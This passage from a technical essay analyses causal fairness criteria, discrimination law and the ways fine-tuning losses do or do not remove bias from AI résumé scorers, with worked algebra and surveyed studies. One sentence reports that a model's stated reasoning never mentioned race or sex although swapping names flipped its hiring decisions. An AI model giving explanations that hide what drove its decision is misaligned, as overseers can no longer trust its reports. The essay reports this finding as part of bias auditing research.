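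Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such a hidden confounder. They showed that if sex has no direct effect on admission, the admission figures must satisfy inequalities that Pearl published in 1995. They then drew a million samples from the range of admission probabilities that the data make plausible, and none violated the inequalities. The figures could therefore arise with or without a direct effect, and Bhadane and colleagues call the fairness of the admissions "undecidable" from these data. If a language model scored the applications, a researcher could measure the direct effect by changing the stated sex on each one. Someone would still have to judge whether the effect through department choice was acceptable.

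The forklift licence is the strongest case against forbidding every indirect effect. Suppose a woman has no licence but would have had one as a man, because men are more often steered into warehouse work. Counterfactual fairness requires the scorer to rate her as if she held the licence, even though the employer could not let her drive. The other criteria avoid this by accepting the effect that flows through the licence. They should accept it only for jobs that involve driving forklifts, since a forklift licence doesn't justify ranking one office worker above another. Because a feature's relevance depends on the job, no single list of acceptable mediators can cover every résumé.

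An effect that flows through a home address usually counts as bias. Binkyte and colleagues hold that an employer typically cannot justify a disparity by where candidates live, but that a record of community service might explain one if it showed suitability for the post. An address also determines travel time, though, which could matter for someone on call at night. In that case, the employer could score travel time directly. A researcher could then check whether the scorer treats two addresses the same when they are equally far from the workplace.

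Whether an effect counts as bias also depends on how an analyst draws the causal graph. *Causal Fairness Analysis* classifies zip code as a confounder. In such a graph, race does not influence zip code, so a scorer can use zip code freely and still satisfy counterfactual fairness. If the analyst adds an arrow from race to zip code, the same scorer's use of zip code violates counterfactual fairness.

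An employment gap is harder to classify than a licence or an address. The missing experience may matter for the job, but the gap can also suggest that an applicant is a mother, which on Nabi and Shpitser's view should not count against her. An analyst can allow both effects by labelling the gap a resolving variable, or rule out both by labelling it a proxy. To allow only the effect of experience, the analyst has to represent recent experience and the model's inference about motherhood separately in the graph, and find a way to measure each.

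### Objections to causal criteria

All of these criteria treat sex or race as a cause distinct from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal graphs misrepresent sex, an objection close to the one Kohler-Hausmann had raised about race. In their view, social relations and meanings partly constitute a social group and are not merely effects of belonging to it. Similarly, being a spouse consists in being married and is not an effect of it. If being a woman in a given society partly consists in being expected to look after children, then an arrow from sex to employment gaps misdescribes the relation.

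Kusner and colleagues reply that denying that race and sex can be causes is counterproductive. They treat an intervention on sex as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. One such intervention is changing the name on a job application, which changes how the reader perceives the applicant's race or sex. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, likewise suggest studying perceived race where it is unclear what changing a person's race would mean.

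This reply works well for measuring how a language model responds to a name or a career gap, because the researcher only edits a text and does not need a theory of what sex is. It is a weaker defense of the distinction between direct and indirect effects. If expectations about childcare are part of what sex means socially, penalizing a career break for childcare may be a way of treating someone as a woman, even if the causal graph shows the effect as indirect. On that view, an effect through a mediator can be as serious as a direct one.

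Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different problem, which arises when an institution adopts a causal criterion as a rule. They consider a college that can admit a limited number of applicants and cares about both graduation and racial diversity. For almost every distribution of applicants, in a precise mathematical sense, the policies that satisfy the common causal criteria are strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is an unconstrained policy that every stakeholder in a large group would prefer. In the college example, that group includes everyone who is neutral or favourable towards both academic preparation and diversity, and the constrained policy produces fewer graduates and a less diverse student body. One prominent definition forces the college to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

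Counterfactual fairness can require giving every applicant the same chance of admission. If nobody can know exactly what test score an applicant would have had as a member of another race, the applicant's chance must equal the average chance over all the scores he or she might have had. For the applicants with the highest chance, the average can equal that maximum only if every one of those possible scores carries the same chance. If the ranges of possible scores overlap enough, the reasoning extends to every applicant. The scorer that subtracted eight months avoided this result only because it treated each candidate's alternative work history as known exactly.

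The result is a good reason not to impose a causal criterion mechanically, but it shows only that a better policy exists, and the improvement may be small. The better policy may also use race explicitly, and the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023. The comparison considers only who is admitted and who graduates. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to mark an applicant down for the effects of racial segregation could accept a worse overall outcome to avoid doing so. The result also doesn't count against measuring indirect effects. An auditor can report that a scorer lowers women's scores by four points through employment gaps without requiring that effect to be zero.

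### Direct and indirect discrimination in law

The law draws a similar distinction. In US employment law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group, when the employer cannot show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. European law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation, from indirect discrimination through an apparently neutral rule that lacks an objective justification.

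Disparate treatment and direct discrimination correspond roughly to a direct effect. Nabi and Shpitser, like Pearl, read the 1996 appeals court ruling as describing a natural direct effect. Disparate impact and indirect discrimination resemble an effect through a non-resolving mediator, since both let the decision-maker offer a justification. An employer could normally justify requiring a licence for a job that involves driving, but not preferring applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

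The legal categories don't always match the causal ones. Disparate treatment in the United States generally requires intent, but a model can respond to a woman's name without anyone intending it. An employer who deliberately uses addresses to exclude Black applicants commits disparate treatment, even though the effect runs through a mediator. Pregnancy is also a mediator on a causal graph, but Congress wrote it into the definition of sex discrimination in 1978, and the European Court of Justice held in 1990 that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination. A penalty for maternity leave may therefore be legally closer to direct discrimination than its place on the graph suggests.

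A disparate impact claim also starts from a disparity, and the claimant does not have to show that sex caused it. Under US enforcement guidelines, for example, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Confounders such as age can affect these rates, so a disparity could support a claim of sex discrimination even if sex caused none of it.

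*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of European non-discrimination law, illustrates another approach by comparing men and women within each Berkeley department, a test known as conditional demographic parity. The apparent bias against women disappears, leaving a bias against men. The calculation is straightforward, but the result depends largely on first deciding that department is a legitimate basis for comparison.

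Correcting an indirect effect can create a legal problem. Loftus and colleagues note that achieving parity often means treating otherwise similar people differently because of a protected attribute, which the law sometimes prohibits. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. An employer who added four points to every woman's score, or subtracted eight months from every woman's gap, could violate this rule. Reducing the penalty for gaps across all applicants would not raise the same problem.

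US federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. Congress had written disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the order could not repeal it or remove employees' right to sue. An employer whose résumé scorer penalizes career breaks is therefore less likely to face enforcement by federal agencies, but rejected applicants can still bring a claim.

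## What a fine-tuning loss constrains and what it leaves free

Suppose an employer decides that its résumé scorer should not lower women's average through employment gaps, and fine-tunes the scorer against sex bias. Whether this changes the penalty for gaps depends on what the training loss measures. The running example is simple enough to work out the effect of each loss exactly. Write the score as:

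f(a, m) = c + αa + βm

As before, a is 1 for a woman and m is 1 for a résumé with a gap. Fine-tuning can change c, α and β, which start at 70, −4 and −10. Assume that half the applicants are women. Since 60% of women and 20% of men have a gap, women's average minus men's is α + 0.4β, which is −8 before fine-tuning.

### Penalizing the model for naming or guessing sex

The loss that pushes paired pronouns towards equal probability can be written as:

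loss = E[ |log P("she" | x) − log P("he" | x)| ]

Here x is a text that does not state the person's sex, and P is the probability the model gives to the next word. The formula contains neither α nor β. If the model computes pronouns and scores separately, training does not change any score, and women still score eight points lower than men on average.

Adversarial training adjusts q, the network that guesses sex from the model's activations h(x), to raise the following quantity, and adjusts the model to lower it:

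E[ log q(A | h(x)) ]

From gaps alone, q could guess correctly 70% of the time, by guessing "woman" for every résumé with a gap and "man" for the rest. To reduce q's accuracy to 50%, which is chance, training must also remove or disguise the information about gaps. If it succeeds completely, the activations have the same distribution for women and men, and so does any score that depends only on them. This loss therefore constrains how the model uses the mediator, but more than one solution satisfies it. The model could ignore gaps altogether, or it could ignore two-thirds of women's gaps and none of men's, since 20% of each group would then appear to have one.

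### Attribute-swap training

With a squared penalty, the attribute-swap loss is:

E[ (f(1, M) − f(0, M))² ] = α²

The gap penalty cancels out of the loss because both versions of the résumé have the same work history. The derivative of the loss is 2α with respect to α and zero with respect to β, so gradient descent moves α from −4 to 0 and leaves β unchanged. The difference between women's and men's averages shrinks from eight points to four, and the remaining four points come entirely from the penalty on employment gaps.

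The cancellation also holds for nonlinear models. Adding any function of the work history m to the scorer leaves f(1, m) − f(0, m) unchanged for every m. A scorer that takes off ten points for a gap therefore has the same swap loss as an otherwise identical scorer that takes off thirty, or none. Zero swap loss requires f(1, m) = f(0, m) but does not constrain f(a, m) − f(a, m′), the difference in score between two work histories for the same person.

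Swap training removes moderation if the examples cover it. The scorer that deducts five extra points when a woman has a career gap left women eleven points behind. If the training pairs include résumés with gaps, reaching zero loss removes both the four-point deduction for being a woman and the extra five, and women end up four points behind. If every pair shows an unbroken career, the loss measures only the four-point deduction. The extra five can then remain, which would leave women seven points behind.

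Lan and colleagues use a swap loss suited to models that predict words. For n prompts that differ only in the demographic term, it is:

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here pᵢ is the model's distribution over next words for prompt i, and p̄ is the average of the n distributions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and the whole expression is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose "nurse" and "doctor" are the only possible words, and the model gives "nurse" a probability of 80% for a young woman in a hospital and 20% for a young man in a hospital. The average is 50%, and the loss is about 0.19. The loss is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, whether both are 50% or both are 80%. It doesn't compare a person in a hospital with a person on a building site, because every prompt in a set shares the same context.

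A model that predicted the same words after every prompt would also have zero loss, but it would be useless. Lan and colleagues' experiments did not produce such a model. LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, averaged 52.31 on the GLUE tests of language understanding before fine-tuning and 52.00 afterwards, although the loss contains no term for language understanding. This modestly supports the assumption that fine-tuning leaves much of what a loss does not measure roughly unchanged.

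### Parity training

Parity training uses the difference between the two groups' averages:

( E[f | A = 1] − E[f | A = 0] )² = (α + 0.4β)²

This time the derivative with respect to β is 0.8(α + 0.4β), not zero, so training changes the penalty for gaps, but only until α + 0.4β reaches zero. Any pair with α = −0.4β meets that condition. *Causal Fairness Analysis* derives the same kind of sum for a simplified model of college admissions. In that model, men's admission rate exceeds women's by 14 percentage points, entirely because men and women choose different departments. A 14-point direct preference for men, with no effect of department, would produce the same difference and the same parity loss.

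Switching from average decisions to error rates does not remove the ambiguity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which proposed equalizing error rates, also proves that no test using only group membership, predictions and true outcomes can distinguish between certain causal structures that people might judge very differently.

Which solution training reaches depends on what else the loss includes. Gradient descent on the parity loss alone moves β by 0.4 points for every point that it moves α, and ends with α = 2.90 and β = −7.24. The penalty for gaps shrinks by about a quarter, and women receive a bonus of nearly three points to offset the rest. But developers rarely minimize a parity loss alone, because they also want the scores to remain useful. Suppose they add a squared penalty for moving away from the original scores. For any required change in the two group averages,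 this squared penalty is smallest when everyone in a group shifts by the same amount, because any variation around that shift adds to the total. The solution is then to raise every woman's score by four points and lower every man's by four, which leaves β at −10 and changes α to +4.

A direct effect of +4 now cancels an indirect effect of −4. Both groups average 64, but a woman without a gap scores 70 and an otherwise identical man scores 66. With a gap, the woman scores 60 and the man scores 56. Equal averages don't guarantee equal pass rates. If the pass mark is 65, everyone without a gap passes and everyone with a gap fails, so 80% of men and 40% of women pass. A developer who wanted equal pass rates would have to include them in the loss.

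The bonus for women reflects a general result. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that the most accurate way to equalize selection rates is to set a separate pass mark for each group, which amounts to adding points for one of them. Whether an employer may do this depends on the law, so many developers hide the protected attribute from the finished model.

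Hiding sex from the scorer can make parity training work on the mediator. If the scorer receives only m, the score is c + βm, and equal averages require β = 0. This removes the penalty on m for everyone, whether or not it was justified. But a real résumé contains many other clues to sex, and a model can use them to rebuild the sex-based bonus. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, and past hiring depended on experience alone. The researchers trained a classifier for parity, with access to hair length but not sex. It nearly equalized hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old practice would have hired, while some long-haired men with little experience benefited.

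Lipton and colleagues found a similar effect with real applications to a master's programme in computer science. They simulated past bias by changing a quarter of women's admissions to rejections, then trained a model for parity without showing it the applicants' sex. The model rejected 43 applicants whom an unconstrained model admitted, including five women whose other characteristics were more typical of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how the model favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning, so the correction can disadvantage women who want to study machine learning.

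### Training again on biased scores

Developers may also try to remove bias by deleting names and pronouns and fitting a new scorer to the old scores. The old scores still contain the four-point penalty for women, so the new scorer applies part of that penalty to employment gaps.

Of every 100 applicants, 60 have no gap, and 20 of those are women. The other 40 have a gap, and 30 of those are women. A scorer without access to sex minimizes squared error by predicting the average old score for each work history, which is 70 − (4 × 1/3) = 68.67 without a gap and 60 − (4 × 3/4) = 57 with one. The new penalty for a gap is therefore 11.67 points, and women average 0.4 × 11.67 = 4.67 points less than men. In general, β changes by α × Cov(A, M) / Var(M), which here is −4 × 0.1 / 0.24 = −1.67. A man with a gap now scores 57 instead of 60 because the gap penalty includes part of the old penalty for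 being a woman.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) gives an example in which some loan clerks set interest rates by salary and race and ignore zip code. A model trained on their decisions without seeing race puts weight on zip code in proportion to its correlation with race. In the paper's simulations, a model that could not see the protected attribute relied more on the correlated feature as the correlation grew. A parity constraint also changed the weights. In one simulation, the constrained model relied increasingly on a feature that had no effect on the original decisions, because this let it use another, predictive feature without breaking the constraint.

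Absorption can also affect attribute-swap training. Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each résumé with the sex changed and keeps the original score as the target. Of the resulting 60 men's résumés without a gap, 40 are originals with a target of 70 and 20 are copies of women's résumés with a target of 66. Their average target is 68.67, the same as when sex was hidden from the scorer, and the average for men with gaps is again 57. Women's résumés have the same two averages. Training on the augmented data therefore leads the scorer to ignore sex and deduct 11.67 points for a gap.

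The same thing happens if the developer adds a swap penalty to ordinary training. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, minimize:

J + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the usual loss for predicting the training labels, g is the model's output before conversion to a probability, x′ is a copy of x with a different identity term, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the labels are the biased scores and λ is very large, the penalty forces α to zero while J moves β towards −11.67. Swap training without labels, as in Lan and colleagues' method, leaves β at −10.

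Grabowicz and colleagues avoid absorption by including the protected attribute when they fit the model, then averaging over it. In the example, fitting recovers the original scorer, and averaging its scores for a woman and a man gives 68 − 10m. Women then score four points lower than men on average, as they do after swap training without labels.

| Correction | α (sex) | β (gap) | Women's average minus men's |
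|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | −10 | −8 |
| Equal probability for "he" and "she" | −4 | −10 | −8 |
| Swap loss alone | 0 | −10 | −4 |
| Parity loss alone | +2.90 | −7.24 | 0 |
| Parity, staying close to the old scores | +4 | −10 | 0 |
| Refitting without sex, or augmentation with the old scores | 0 | −11.67 | −4.67 |

Every row describes a fully trained two-variable scorer. A large network fine-tuned for a few thousand steps may still be far from these values.

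### Mediators in the text and mediators in the network

Attribute-swap training holds an employment gap fixed because the gap is part of the text. A mediator inside the model, such as a lower estimate of competence formed from stated sex alone, can change with the swap. If that estimate lowers a woman's score by four points, that difference is part of f(1, m) − f(0, m), and the swap loss includes it. If training brings the loss to zero on a prompt, the effects of stated sex on the output through all internal routes must add up to zero on that prompt.

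The direct effect of gender on a score and its effect through estimated competence can cancel out without each being zero. Training might correct the model's low estimate of women's competence, or it might leave the estimate alone and add four points to women's scores at a later layer. The scores would be the same either way. But if the estimate is left alone and someone then asks the model to draft a reference letter, the low estimate could still affect the wording, because the four points only correct the score.

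Fine-tuning can fail in two ways. A penalty for employment gaps survives swap training because both résumés in each pair have the same gap, so the loss does not constrain how the model treats the gap. This would be true even if training worked perfectly on every possible résumé, and adding more such pairs would not help. A response to stated sex can also disappear from résumé scores but reappear in reference letters, because the training did not generalize from scores to letters. The developer could address this by adding pairs of letter-writing prompts.

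Garg and colleagues measured how far this kind of training generalizes in classifiers that estimate whether an online comment is toxic. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They trained with swaps among 35 identity terms and held back 12 others. Under the strongest penalty, the average change in predicted toxicity when one training term replaced another fell from 0.140 to 0.002. For the held-back terms, it fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

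Generalization to new sentences was much better. In one variant, Garg and colleagues applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, because changing the group named in an insult can change whether it is an insult. The effect of a swap also fell on toxic comments, from 0.241 to 0.029. This probably happened because training had made the model's internal representations of the identity terms much more alike, which affected every sentence containing them. This generalization was unwelcome, since the classifiers became worse at recognizing toxic comments, including some that were toxic because of the group they named.

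These were small networks from 2018, and a current language model may well generalize better to a new identity term. But however well it generalizes from "man" and "woman", the swap loss still doesn't cover an employment gap.

### Rewriting the mediator too

One answer is to make the swaps more ambitious. Instead of changing only the name and pronouns, the developer could rewrite a woman's résumé as the one she would have had as a man. The loss becomes:

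E[ (f(1, M(1)) − f(0, M(0)))² ]

Suppose that 20% of candidates would have a gap whether they were men or women, 40% would have one only as women, and 40% would have none. The loss is then 0.6α² + 0.4(α + β)², which is zero only if α and β are both zero. This training therefore does remove the penalty for gaps, and in effect it trains for counterfactual fairness.

The second résumé is hard to write because the developer needs a causal model of how sex affects work histories and how a work history appears in a text. Some women with a gap in their work history would have had one as men too. For the others, removing the gap means adding a year or two of work, and perhaps a promotion, a better reference and a more recent qualification. If the developer uses a language model to rewrite the résumés, that model's stereotypes can enter the training data. The model might turn a female nurse into a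 male engineer, and the scorer would then learn that nursing and engineering deserve the same score.

Even a simple text can need more than one substitution. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church", whose counterpart is "Jews go to temple". They suggest using a generative model to make such edits, but leave it to future work. Lan and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of equalizing predictions, since Christians really are more likely than members of other religions to be in churches.

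This training has the same problem with the forklift licence as counterfactual fairness does. If the licence should still count, the developer must leave it unchanged in the rewritten résumé. In choosing what to edit, the developer therefore makes the same judgment about acceptable routes that a causal criterion would require, but the judgment is less visible.

### Training that spreads beyond its examples

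The more serious objection is that a network uses the same weights to process sex and gaps, so training that changes its response to sex may also change its response to gaps.

A slightly larger model shows how. Suppose the network first combines sex and the gap into a single internal quantity, which might represent doubt about the candidate's commitment, and then subtracts a multiple of it from 70:

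f(a, m) = 70 − w(ua + vm)

The original scores require wu = 4 and wv = 10. Training can lower the swap loss, (wu)², by shrinking u, which affects only the response to sex, or by shrinking w, which also weakens the penalty for gaps. Under gradient descent with very small steps, w² − u² stays constant, so whichever of w and u starts smaller goes to zero.

Two networks can give every candidate identical scores before training and both reach a swap loss of zero, yet differ in whether they still penalize gaps. In a network with w = 1, u = 4 and v = 10, training drives w to zero, which removes the penalty for gaps along with the penalty for women. In a network with w = 10, u = 0.4 and v = 1, training drives u to zero, and a gap still lowers a candidate's score by 9.99 points. The loss therefore allows the mediated effect to survive but does not guarantee that it will. Knowing the loss formula and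 the original scores is not enough to predict the outcome, because it depends on how the network computes its scores.

How far the effects of fine-tuning spread is therefore an empirical question. Several recent studies offer indirect evidence. They test whether reducing bias on one protected attribute changes bias on others, but not whether it changes the model's response to a mediator such as an employment gap. If mitigation aimed at gender reliably reduced bias about religion or disability, it would be more plausible that it also reduced a penalty for employment gaps.

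Lan and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They trained five small models, three English and two French, on gender and race only, then tested them on seven other categories with CrowS-Pairs. This benchmark measures how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than a less stereotyped one, and 50% is ideal. Scores moved closer to 50 in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and category. BERT's score went from 71.39 to 43.81 for religion and from 67.92 to 45.24 for sexual orientation. But other scores moved further from 50. BERT's score for age went from 55.23 to 63.22, TinyBERT's for sexual orientation from 47.62 to 65.48, and the French model CamemBERT's for disability from 62.12 to 77.27.

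Other studies have found less benefit. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning methods such as counterfactual augmentation do well on particular datasets or categories but generalize poorly to others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four methods on ten models, targeting one of race, gender, religion and profession at a time. It used a score that rewards both coherent language and a balance between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The score improved significantly on the targeted category in only 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly on untargeted categories in 31.5%, though it sometimes improved on untargeted categories too.

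These figures are limited evidence about fine-tuning, partly because none of the four methods is ordinary fine-tuning. Two alter the model's activations as it runs, one adds instructions to the prompt, and one edits the weights using small auxiliary networks. A lower score can also mean that the model became less coherent rather than more biased. And if a method often fails on its own target, its side effects are a poor guide to those of a method that succeeds.

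In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used direct preference optimization, a standard form of preference training, to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the gender questions from BBQ. BBQ is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. Half of its questions give enough information to identify the right person, and the other half are ambiguous, so the right answer is that the text does not settle the matter. With both halves combined, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen.

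The ambiguous questions gave a more mixed result:

| Change in accuracy on ambiguous questions, in points | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +6.55 | +11.55 | +1.48 |
| Age | +1.94 | +6.35 | +8.38 |
| Disability | +2.20 | −3.98 | +4.24 |
| Physical appearance | −11.02 | −14.34 | −2.41 |

Llama also lost 5.63 points on sexual orientation. An audit that reported only the overall averages would have missed all of these losses.

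The gains and losses in accuracy do not directly measure changes in bias. Training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from learning its format. Mistral often failed to give a valid answer before training and rarely did so afterwards. On ambiguous questions, a model loses accuracy whenever it picks either person, even the one who does not fit the stereotype. Half of the training questions rewarded the models for choosing a person when the text supported it, so they may have become more likely to choose in general. For physical appearance, accuracy on the questions with a clear answer rose by 25 points in Mistral and 20 in Llama, which fits that explanation. But the same training made all three models more cautious about race, so a general tendency to choose cannot explain all the results.

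## Evidence from attributes in the text: colleges, dialect and qualifications

To test how a model treats an employment gap or a college, researchers can change only that feature in a text and check whether the model's decision changes. This is more direct than measuring accuracy on benchmark questions, which is a poor guide to how the model treats such features. If the decision changes, the model may be responding to the feature itself or to the race or sex it infers from the feature. Researchers have rarely fine-tuned a language model specifically against bias and then run tests like these. Most have tested finished models, which developers had trained for good behaviour in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of any particular loss.

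### Colleges that signal race

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks took anonymized résumés for information technology jobs and added a line to each saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni tech network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which the study classes as predominantly white. Four open models, three of Google's Gemma models and one from Mistral, decided whether to interview each candidate for a job at Meta. The prompts included Meta's description of its culture and one of four instructions meant to prevent bias.

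All four models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The table gives average gaps in interview rates, in percentage points. A positive number means a higher rate for candidates with Black names or from historically Black colleges.

| Model | Gap between names | Gap between colleges | College gap after editing activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
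| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

One line about an alumni network had at least about two-thirds as much effect as a name. Without the details about Meta, the same instructions kept the gap between names to about two points at most, so a simpler test that omitted those details would have missed most of the bias. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias either. When Claude 4 Sonnet reasoned before answering, changing the candidate's name and pronouns flipped its decision on 63 résumés, but none of its explanations mentioned race or sex.

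A candidate's college is a proxy for race, but Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that it can also signal prestige, region and academic focus. Prestige alone probably doesn't explain the gaps, since the models preferred the other two colleges even though the usual US rankings place Georgetown and Emory higher. Still, the gaps by themselves don't show that the models inferred race. The last column of the table provides better evidence.

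### Directional ablation

Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations. The list defines a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in that space. Directional ablation removes the information along one such direction.

To find the race direction, Karvonen and Marks ran each model on a separate set of short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, in versions with Black and with white people. They averaged the activations for each version, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each component by its standard deviation. Rescaled to length one, the result is the direction u. The simplest form of ablation changes an activation v to:

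v′ = v − ⟨v, u⟩u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the projection, meaning how far v extends along u. This sets the projection to zero, which badly damaged the Gemma-3 models in early trials. Karvonen and Marks therefore used a variant, affine concept editing, that sets the projection to b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose texts about Black people average 3 along the direction and texts about white people average 1. Then b is 2, and the edit sets every activation's component along that direction to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and for every token, using a race direction and a sex direction together.

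The edit cut the average size of the college gap from 5.0 points to 1.1. The race direction came from names in other texts, not from colleges, so this is good evidence that the models treated the colleges largely as signs of race. It isn't conclusive, because the edit changed more than the response to race in Gemma-3 12B, where it also raised the share of candidates interviewed from 54% to 69%. Removing the sex direction may also account for some of the drop in the college gap, because Morehouse is a men's college.

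If names and colleges affect the decision through the same internal representation of race, attribute-swap training on names could reduce the effect of both by weakening the link between that representation and the decision. But training could also reach zero loss by stopping names from activating the representation, in which case colleges would still activate it and affect the decision. Karvonen and Marks used instructions and edits rather than fine-tuning, so their experiment doesn't show which would happen.

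### Dialect and human feedback

The best-known evidence that training can remove one kind of racial bias and leave another comes from research on dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched-guise test, which sociolinguists have used since 1960. In the original test, people hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues instead used prompts that did not mention race, gave language models tweets in African American English and equivalents in Standard American English, and looked at which traits the models attributed to the writers.

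According to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 described speakers of African American English as dirty, stupid or lazy. Gupta reports in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* that ChatGPT and similar tools produced words like "brilliant" and "ambitious" when asked directly about Black people, but words like "suspicious" and "ignorant" when only the dialect indicated race.

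*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes the 2024 study as finding the widest split between stated race and dialect in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that human monitoring curbed overt racism but had no effect on dialect bias. We would expect this from step 4 of the argument. A rater can easily mark down an insulting remark about Black people, but a rater who sees one conversation at a time can't tell that the model would have treated the same request better in another dialect.

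GPT-4 differs from GPT-2 in size and training data as well as in human feedback, which weakens the comparison. The overt half of the pattern is also not universal. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of probe and scored the traits by how favourable people find them. Every model it tested associated African Americans with unfavourable traits even when the prompt named the group.

Training on human feedback may even strengthen dialect bias. A reward model predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and its predictions often serve as the training signal. If those predictions penalize a dialect, training will tend to reinforce the bias against it. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that reward models are about 4% less accurate on average with texts in African American Language, often score them lower, and steer conversations towards mainstream English. The dialect is also scarce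 in pretraining data, making up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

Studies of newer models find that dialect still matters, though its effect varies more. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of equivalent tweets on a numerical scale, either one at a time or in direct comparison, and found more bias in the comparisons. An audit that scores one text at a time could therefore understate the bias of a system that ranks applicants against each other. Tonneau and colleagues found more mixed results, and OLMo-2 showed dialect gaps even though it never labelled the users as Black.

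The right remedy depends on why the model responds to a dialect. If it infers race from the dialect, removing its response to race should help. If it responds to the wording itself, perhaps because it associates nonstandard grammar with ignorance, the bias could survive even if its response to race were completely removed. Developers would then have to train on matched texts in two dialects, which are hard to produce. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) needed 260 sentences in four varieties of English for a study of housing decisions. A language model wrote the versions in two Nigerian varieties, and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them. The paper notes that the features in those sentences reflect what a model has learned about the varieties, which may differ from how people use them.

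### Equal qualifications, unequal rewards

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared how stated attributes affect the hiring decisions of 20 aligned models and nine base models across 177 US occupations. They used labour-market data to generate 100 candidates per occupation and wrote a résumé for each. They made eight copies of every résumé, one for each combination of sex, race (Black or white) and disability, and stated all three attributes near the top. Each model chose between two differently qualified candidates 70,800 times.

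The researchers summarized the choices with a logistic regression:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = Σ β(dᵢ − dⱼ) + δ·(Xᵢ − Xⱼ) + λ(pᵢ − pⱼ)

Here d is 1 if a candidate belongs to a group and 0 otherwise, X is the candidate's qualifications, and p is the position in the prompt. β is the advantage a group member has over an equally qualified candidate outside the group. Across the aligned models, women were 13% more likely to win such a comparison and Black candidates 8% more likely, while disabled candidates were 6% less likely. In past field experiments with human employers, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants received 41% fewer than applicants without disabilities.

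Ten of the aligned models had a base model with the same architecture, so Wang and colleagues could estimate the effect of alignment. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and increased the disability penalty by 152%.

These percentages need some care, because alignment also increased the weight on every qualification, by between 235% and 352%. Base models chose almost at random, which pushes all the coefficients towards zero. Dividing each group's coefficient by the coefficient for a year of education removes most of this effect:

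| Group | β, base | β, aligned | In years of education, base | In years of education, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black candidates | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled candidates | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

On this measure, the two advantages barely grew and the disability penalty shrank by almost half. When measured against grades instead of education, the advantages grew by 40% to 50% and the disability penalty still shrank. But applicants face the absolute effect, and a stated disability lowers their chances more in an aligned model than in a base model.

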